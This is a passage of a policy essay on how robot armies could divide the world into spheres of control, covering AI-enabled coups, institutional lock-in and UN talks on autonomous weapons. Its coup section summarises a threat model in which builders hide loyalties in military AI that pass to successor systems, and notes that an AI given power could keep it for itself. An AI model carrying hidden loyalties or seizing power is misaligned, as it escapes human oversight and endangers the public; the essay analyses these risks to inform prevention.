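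Readers of *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* disagreed about whether a ruler with robots could rule without people's consent. One argued that no number of robots can secure a mine against a truly hostile population unless the ruler is willing to kill or expel nearly everyone nearby. Another thought the whole question depended on whether the ruler was willing to do this. The first reader's objection is stronger for a modern city than for an automated mine in a desert, where the owner may need nothing from the few people nearby.

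Even a selfish ruler might prefer to pay people to accept his rule. In the earlier example of an occupied country of 10 million, security with robots cost $8.4 billion a year, or $840 per inhabitant. If $500 a year in benefits for each person made most of that security unnecessary, the ruler would save money by paying it. But cheaper robots would reduce the amount worth paying. If security cost only $100 per inhabitant, people could expect less than $100 from a ruler who cared only about saving money.

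Rivalry between spheres might help the people inside them, as it sometimes did during the Cold War. In 1952 the US Justice Department told the Supreme Court that racial discrimination provided material for communist propaganda. But that argument had force because the United States wanted the support of people in other countries. People could also leave one bloc for the other, and about 3.5 million had left East Germany by 1961, when its government built the Berlin Wall to keep its workers. A power that had automated its economy would have less reason to stop people from leaving, and its rivals would have less reason to admit them.

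### Coups with machines

Political rights could also disappear suddenly. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could let a very small group seize power, even in an established democracy. People staging a coup without AI need soldiers and officials to cooperate, or at least to stay out of the way (discussed in Filan's interview with Davidson, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, 2025). Machines that do those people's jobs could remove that need.

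The report describes several ways to do this. A head of state could openly order that military AI systems obey him personally, whatever the law requires. The people who build the systems could hide a loyalty to themselves in the software. If those systems helped design their successors, they could pass the loyalty on. Or a company's leaders could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to plan a coup and break into military networks.

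Such a plot would also be dangerous for the plotters. A reader in the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups* pointed out that they would have to trust AI to take power for them, with few people to help them control it. An AI with different aims could then keep the power for itself. A ruler can make a coup harder by dividing his forces so that no single group controls them all, though the separate forces may then fight each other. Saudi Arabia has long kept a National Guard separate from its army, and a future ruler could buy his robots from several makers.

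Today's ground robots would be little help in such a coup, because nearly all of them need human operators. Even with autonomous machines, a successful coup would not necessarily end the division of the world. The new ruler would inherit the old one's machines and perhaps his borders, and would have good reason to reassure the other powers while he secured his position.

### Institutions that could last for millions of years

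When a dictator dies, the successor often has different goals. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced AI could remove this source of change. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people do. An institution run by such systems could store a detailed description of its goals and, whenever a new question came up, consult an AI that understood them. It could also use loyal machines to prevent revolts.

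Copying makes this kind of memory very reliable. Suppose an institution keeps three copies of its goals, each with a 1 percent chance of becoming corrupted in a year, and replaces any copy that disagrees with the other two. The chance that at least two become corrupted in the same year is about 1 in 3,400. With five copies, the chance that a majority become corrupted is about 1 in 100,000. These figures hold only if the copies fail independently. A mistake in the original description or a flaw in shared software would affect all of them.

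The three authors conclude that such an institution could last for at least millions of years if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and gave it the means to defend itself. They do not claim that this will happen. Holden Karnofsky, who has used the idea in his own writing on AI, calls it one of the weakest points in his argument that this century could shape the very long-term future (Cold Takes, *Weak point in “most important century”: lock-in*).

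Expecting a world of several spheres to last requires further assumptions. *What is lock-in?* quotes Riedel's definition of lock-in, which requires one top-level decision-maker whose values never change. Three powers with unchanging values could still destroy one another. For their division to last, none of them could gain a lead large enough to overpower another, or wrongly believe that it had one. Each would have to protect its machines from sabotage by the others, and they would have to settle every serious dispute without a war that changed the borders.

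Even small yearly risks add up over such long periods. Suppose each of three spheres has a 0.1 percent chance of collapsing in any year, and each of the three pairs has a 0.1 percent chance of fighting a war that ends the division. The chance that the division lasts a century is then 0.999⁶⁰⁰, or about 55 percent, and the chance that it lasts a thousand years is about 0.25 percent. An even chance of lasting a million years would require a total yearly risk of about 1 in 1.4 million. Nobody has a good way to estimate such a small risk of war between great powers.

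AI might reduce the risk if it helped the powers make promises they could not break. If each power could inspect the others' AI systems and confirm that the systems would obey a treaty, the commitment problem between rising and declining powers would become much smaller. But each government would have to show its enemies the software that controls its army, and the inspectors might learn how to disable it.

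### What could upset the division

If borders followed military strength alone, unequal growth would keep moving them. In the exponential model, with k at 0.2, a power whose strength grew 2 percent a year faster than its rival's would push the border about 50 km towards the rival each year. Cheaper transport would lower k and make the division less stable. With k at 0.1, the border would move about 100 km a year. If one power's robot economy grew by 40 percent a year and its rival's economy grew by 5 percent, the border would move about 720 km a year with k at 0.2.

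Real borders don't closely follow the balance of strength, especially between nuclear powers. The American economy was always larger than the Soviet one, yet the border between the blocs in Europe hardly moved for 40 years. But a declining power may fight before it becomes too weak, or a rising one may demand land to match its new strength. In *The Singleton Paradox*, Zweibelson (2023) considers the extreme case, in which one AI-run authority could take control of everything. He thinks this might end war, but that the attempt to build such a system could start a catastrophic war between those who had one and those trying to develop one.

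Rival powers can also fight over places of little value. In March 1969 China and the Soviet Union, both nuclear-armed, fought over a small uninhabited island in the Ussuri River, and dozens of soldiers died. Robots might have made such a clash easier to start and to stop. Three spheres spanning the world would have many such islands, straits and stretches of desert between them.

An automated army can fail all at once, which a human army rarely does. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. A similar mistake in a robot army's software could leave a whole sphere undefended for hours. Its rivals might attack, or its own leaders might mistake the failure for the start of an attack and fire their nuclear missiles. Using several kinds of software would make a total failure less likely, but each kind would need its own engineers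 and updates.

Enemies can cause such failures deliberately. In September 2024 Israel detonated thousands of pagers that its intelligence service had filled with explosives and sold through front companies to Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement. A great power would check its equipment more carefully than Hezbollah did and make more of it at home. But it would also have far more to check, and someone who found a hidden flaw in its software might be able to turn its weapons against it. Together, unequal growth and sabotage make a division among several powers look much less durable than a single world state with the same technology.

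### Whether there would be fewer wars

A settled division could prevent some wars because fewer governments would be free to start them. The 193 members of the United Nations form 18,528 pairs of states that could fight each other, while three spheres would form only three pairs, though this comparison greatly exaggerates the benefit because most of those pairs of states would never have fought. The collapse of the Soviet Union is better evidence. Wars soon broke out between Armenia and Azerbaijan, in Tajikistan and in Chechnya, over disputes that Moscow had mostly kept from turning into wars.

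Dominant powers have also used force within their own spheres. Soviet troops crushed Hungary's revolt in 1956 and invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968, and the United States invaded the Dominican Republic in 1965. Rulers who risked only machines might do this more readily, though it is uncertain how much concern for soldiers restrains leaders today. In *Drafting restraint*, Margulies describes the evidence that conscription makes countries less likely to start wars as inconclusive at best.

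A division that greatly reduced small wars could still lead to more deaths overall if it made a war between the spheres more likely. Wars have killed very roughly 200,000 people a year in the 2020s. Suppose a division prevented all of those deaths, but a war between two spheres would kill 100 million people. On average, the division would cause more deaths than it prevented if it raised the yearly chance of such a war by more than 0.2 percentage points. If it prevented only half of today's war deaths, that threshold would fall to 0.1 points.

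Peace between the powers would not protect people from their own rulers. China was at peace with the other great powers when its government's policies caused the famine of 1959–61, which killed tens of millions of people. Officials hid the shortages while the state kept taking grain from the villages. The famine eventually forced the government to change course, partly because it needed peasants to grow food. People in a fully automated sphere might not have this leverage over their rulers, and they would have nowhere better to go if all the other spheres worked the same way.

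## Measures that could prevent the division

Governments have discussed limits on autonomous weapons for more than a decade without agreeing on a binding treaty. Such a treaty would address the first step of the scenario, the replacement of soldiers. If people had to take part in every decision to attack, a ruler would still need people who could refuse. Other measures are meant to address later steps by making the use of force more damaging to the attacker, territory harder to take, or conquest less rewarding.

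### A treaty on autonomous weapons

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Its protocols cover weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. From 2024 to 2026, a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) worked out what a new agreement could contain.

The GGE on LAWS's draft *Rolling text* (December 2025) covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operator. It would ban weapons that nobody could use without breaking international humanitarian law, which protects civilians and limits suffering in war. It would also ban any use whose effects an army cannot anticipate and limit. States could keep the remaining weapons under "context-appropriate human judgement and control", for example by restricting where and for how long a weapon operates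 and how many attacks it can make on its own.

The group adopted a weaker version in September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and some other states insisted on changes. The final text no longer refers to the design and development of weapons, or to whether their behaviour is predictable and explainable. In a United Nations transcript of the group's last day, the chair explained that the definition depends on what a weapon can do, whatever its main purpose. It covers a weapon that chooses its own targets within a category, such as any tank in an area. It apparently does not cover a weapon sent against a particular formation its operators have identified, even if the weapon picks the individual vehicles.

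In October 2026, 163 states in the UN General Assembly voted for negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against, and China was among nine that abstained, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. But members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons decide by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement. When their review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, Russia held up the agenda by objecting to the participation of observers such as the European Union.

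The table lists the main proposals, which come from The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* and WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*.

| Who | Proposal |
|---|---|
| United States | Five years of talks on a non-binding agreement |
| Britain, France and Germany | Negotiations on an agreement that might or might not be binding |
| The conference chair | Two years to negotiate a binding protocol |
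| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | Negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control |

The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise close to the British, French and German proposal. The experts have two years to develop an agreement and can recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that about 100 countries had wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The United States argues that existing law is enough. Russia's delegate said at a preparatory meeting that each state should decide for itself how people control such weapons, according to the United Nations' transcript, *Seventh Review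 Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

Ukraine was among the countries that supported or would accept a protocol, according to LB.ua. Such a protocol would not restrict most of Ukraine's ground robots, because people steer nearly all of them.

Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could negotiate it without the countries that object, as happened with the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines. The United States, Russia and China never joined that ban. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave it because they feared a Russian attack. A treaty on autonomous weapons might therefore bind mainly the states that the great powers could dominate, and only until those states felt threatened.

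### What a rule on human judgement would leave out

Even a treaty that required a person to approve every attack would let armies replace most of their soldiers. If 1,000 armed drones each found one target an hour and an operator took two minutes to judge each target, 34 operators on duty would be enough. Keeping that many on duty around the clock would take about 140 people working 40-hour weeks. If operators took 20 seconds per target, as Israeli analysts reportedly did with Lavender, six on duty would be enough.

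Such a rule would allow remotely operated drones, which Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) distinguishes from autonomous weapons. It would also not affect supply, evacuation, scouting or mine clearance, the jobs in which Ukraine's machines have kept the most soldiers out of danger, because none of these involves an attack.

The rule would leave some people able to refuse an unlawful order. But a ruler could find 140 loyal operators much more easily than 10,000 loyal infantrymen, and could replace the few who refused.

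The Red Cross wants a stricter treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly. This would do more to prevent spheres of control, because an occupier's machines could not fire into a crowd on their own. The occupier would need people to operate the guns, though they could do so remotely instead of as soldiers on the street.

### Whether anyone could check

Inspectors can count missiles and measure guns, but a remotely operated drone and an autonomous one may differ only in their software. A government could show inspectors a drone that waits for human approval, then install a different program after they leave.

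The December draft calls for each state to review its own weapons and investigate its own incidents, but it includes no outside inspections. Türkiye, which opposes a binding treaty, said on the expert group's last day that nothing in the final report should require states to share source code or training data. Without access to the code, outsiders would have to judge a weapon mainly by how it behaved in battle.

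Armies could keep tamper-resistant records of who approved each attack and let investigators examine them after a suspicious strike. Investigators might then catch an army that broke the rule repeatedly. But the records would also reveal the army's tactics and the weaknesses of its weapons, so a government at war would be reluctant to share the records.

### Limits on numbers

A limit on the number of uncrewed weapons would affect the second step of the scenario, because a state could no longer turn a larger industry into an ever larger robot army. The great powers accepted a similar limit on warships in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which allowed Britain and the United States 525,000 tons of battleships and battlecruisers each, and Japan 315,000. Battleships took years to build in shipyards that were hard to hide, so cheating on their number was difficult. The treaty did not limit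 the number of cruisers, so the navies competed in those instead. Japan announced in 1934 that it would leave the treaty, and the limits expired two years later.

The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe limited NATO and the Soviet-led alliance to 20,000 tanks each between the Atlantic and the Urals. It defined a tank as an armoured vehicle weighing at least 16.5 tonnes with a gun of at least 75 millimetres, criteria that inspectors could check. Its members destroyed more than 50,000 weapons. But before signing, the Soviet Union had moved tens of thousands of weapons east of the Urals, where the limits did not apply. Russia suspended its participation in 2007 and withdrew in 2023.

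Small drones are much harder to count than tanks because many have civilian uses. A farm drone that sprays crops can also drop grenades, and a ground robot that carries water can also carry explosives. If a treaty limited only armed drones, a state could evade the limit by storing its drones and bombs separately.

Fast production makes the problem worse, because a country that made drones as quickly as Ukraine did in 2025 could add 100,000 in little more than a week. Inspectors would also miss many hidden stocks. If a state hid drones in 10 of its 1,000 warehouses and inspectors visited 50 at random, they would have only a 40 percent chance of finding any.

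A limit on the size of armies could also help attackers. In the earlier model of a front, the attacker broke through when both armies were small but not when both were large, so a treaty that kept them small could leave the defender less safe than it would be without one.

Limits on robot warships, long-range strike aircraft and heavy armed ground vehicles look more practical than limits on short-range drones. The larger machines take longer to build and are harder to hide, and a great power needs them to dominate distant countries. A small state could still defend its border with short-range drones. However, the United States and China would have to agree on a ratio between their forces, and each would have reason to refuse one that preserved the other's lead.

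### Keeping soldiers in the fighting

Simmons-Edler and colleagues, who fear that machines will make wars more frequent, propose that armies keep a significant human presence in battle. This would affect the third step of the scenario, because a government that sent robots would still have to risk some of its own people.

In the earlier bargaining example, a state holding half of what was in dispute had reason to demand more because using robots kept its expected losses from war so low. If it also had to risk soldiers, the greater expected losses could remove that reason.

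Governments sometimes put soldiers in danger on purpose. Since 2017, NATO has stationed troops from many of its members in Poland and the Baltic states. The original battle groups were too small to stop a large invasion, but an attack on them would have killed soldiers from several countries and drawn their governments into the war. But these troops were there to protect allies, and no government appears to have accepted a duty to endanger its own troops when it attacks someone else.

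Few governments would accept a rule that made them let soldiers die doing work a machine could do, especially if they were short of soldiers. Ukraine could not accept one while fighting an invasion. Applying the rule only to forces outside their own country would be fairer to defenders and would still cover most of the wars that could create spheres of control.

The proposal would also be easy to evade. A government could send soldiers whose deaths cause it little trouble at home, as Russia did when it recruited prisoners and used North Korean troops in the Kursk region. In the studies of public opinion, people did not clearly support a war more when it endangered fewer of their own soldiers, so the proposal depends on leaders caring about casualties more than voters seem to.

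### Arming small states

Giving small states the means to defend themselves would hinder the fourth step by making their territory harder to take. They would need large stocks of drones, mines and air defences before a war began, because an attacker could block deliveries afterwards. How well this works depends on whether machines continue to give defenders an advantage.

Ukraine is the largest trial so far. Latvia and Britain have led a coalition of about 20 countries that supplies it with drones. In 2024 Denmark began paying Ukrainian manufacturers directly to produce weapons for Ukraine's army. This kept factories and skills in Ukraine and let it change designs without waiting for a foreign supplier.

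A state can also attack with weapons it bought for defence. Azerbaijan, a country of about ten million people, bought drones from Israel and Turkey after losing a war to Armenian forces in the 1990s. In 2020 it used them to retake much of the land it had lost. It took the rest of Nagorno-Karabakh in 2023, and about 100,000 Armenians fled. The territory belonged to Azerbaijan under international law, but a state without a legal claim could use drones just as effectively.

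Sending weapons to a small state slowly can worsen the commitment problem, because a neighbour may attack before the weapons arrive. Suppliers can reduce this danger by delivering quickly, or by promising to fight beside the small state until its own defences are ready.

### Joint production and middle-power networks

Middle powers could avoid depending on one great power for their drones by sharing factories, satellites and software among themselves. They have the money to do so. According to SIPRI, Germany, Britain, France, Japan and South Korea together spent about $338 billion on their armed forces in 2024, slightly more than its estimate for China.

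Sharing production among countries helps most when every important part has more than one supplier. Suppose a drone needs ten imported parts, and in a crisis each supplying country has a 10 percent chance of withholding its part. The chance of getting all ten parts is about 35 percent with one supplier for each, and about 90 percent with two independent suppliers for each.

Europe's satellite navigation system, Galileo, shows that middle powers can build their own satellite networks, although it took them decades. A European replacement for Starshield is still years away. Until alternatives exist, a shared reserve of terminals, magnets and batteries would at least give middle powers time to adapt if a great power cut them off.

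Partners can also block one another's arms transfers. Germany helped build the Eurofighter Typhoon and for years prevented Britain from selling more of them to Saudi Arabia, until it dropped its objection in January 2024. In 2022 Switzerland refused to let Germany send Ukraine Swiss-made ammunition for its Gepard anti-aircraft guns. A network of middle powers would need rules that stop members from withholding parts during a war, but some governments would dislike losing control over where their weapons go.

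Dependence on China for magnets is the hardest to remove. New mines and processing plants elsewhere could supply magnets, but these would probably cost more, so governments would have to keep buying them in peacetime to keep the plants open.

### Refusing to recognise conquest

Sanctions and non-recognition could reduce the motive for conquest. Other states would refuse to recognize the conqueror's claim to captured land, and might refuse to buy what the land produces. In the earlier example of an occupied country, sanctions that cost the occupier more than $1.6 billion a year would cancel the profit that robots had made possible.

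In 1932 the United States refused to recognise Japan's conquest of Manchuria, but Japan stayed until 1945. The United States also never recognised the Soviet annexation of the Baltic states in 1940, which helped them regain independence in 1991 as restored states instead of new ones. Iraq lost Kuwait within seven months, but only because a large army drove it out.

A great power can withstand sanctions better than Iraq could. Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves in 2022, and 143 states condemned its annexation of four Ukrainian regions that October. Russia kept fighting and found other buyers for its oil. Sanctions can also give a state a new reason for conquest. When the United States and its partners cut off Japan's oil in 1941, Japan invaded the Dutch East Indies to get more. Great powers that expect embargoes have good reason to take control of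 mines and chip factories before a war.

Non-recognition would be even less effective against spheres of control, because the dominant power does not need to annex territory. After the Soviet Union crushed Hungary's revolt in 1956, it left the country formally independent. For several years, the UN General Assembly declined to accept the credentials of the new government's delegates, but the delegates kept their seats and Soviet troops stayed in Hungary.

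### Who may command the machines

Domestic rules could preserve some of the restraint that is lost when autonomous weapons replace soldiers. The best-known American rule is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and updated in 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to control each attack, though people sometimes think it does.

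Under the directive, three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development begins, and senior officials must approve them again before troops receive them. The deputy secretary of defence can waive these reviews in cases of urgent military need. Congress requires the Pentagon to report waivers and changes to the directive, but the Pentagon can make those changes without asking Congress first. The rules also do not limit how many autonomous weapons one person may command.

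In their work on AI-enabled coups, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that no single person direct enough military AI systems to seize power, and that governments buy these systems from several suppliers. A state could also require officials from separate institutions to approve any use of autonomous weapons inside the country. But a leader who already controlled most of the machines could ignore these rules, so governments would have to build the limits on control into the command software before buying large numbers of weapons.

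Older laws on war may fail because legislators wrote them with soldiers in mind. The American War Powers Resolution of 1973 generally requires a president to end hostilities within 60 days unless Congress approves them or extends the deadline. In 2011 the Obama administration argued that its bombing of Libya did not amount to hostilities, partly because American forces were in little danger. The Trump administration made a similar argument in 2025 about its strikes, many of them by drones, on boats it accused of carrying drugs. Congress could close this gap by defining hostilities by the harm American weapons do, whether or not Americans are in danger.

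Such rules protect citizens more than people in other countries. A parliament with full control over its robot army could still vote to use it against a weak neighbour.

### Measures that work against each other

Arming many states makes conquest harder but speeds up the replacement of soldiers. Every country that buys drones for defence gives its neighbours a reason to buy them too, and larger orders make the machines cheaper. If each doubling of total production cut the price by 15 percent, a tenfold increase would reduce the price of a $30,000 ground robot to about $17,500. Governments that now find soldiers cheaper would reconsider, and great powers could buy at the lower price as well.

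A rule that a person must approve every attack could make small states more dependent on whichever great power owns the satellites that link their weapons to operators. A rule requiring human presence would most burden Israel, South Korea and other rich countries with few people to spare, although limiting it to operations abroad would avoid much of that burden.

Small states could stock short-range drones while the great powers limited their long-range autonomous weapons. Together, these measures would make invasion harder without giving every government the means to attack distant countries. But short-range drones can still strike distant targets if they are first carried close to them. In June 2025 Ukraine used 117 small drones, which it had hidden in trucks and driven close to Russian air bases, to hit bombers, including some at a base in Siberia more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine.
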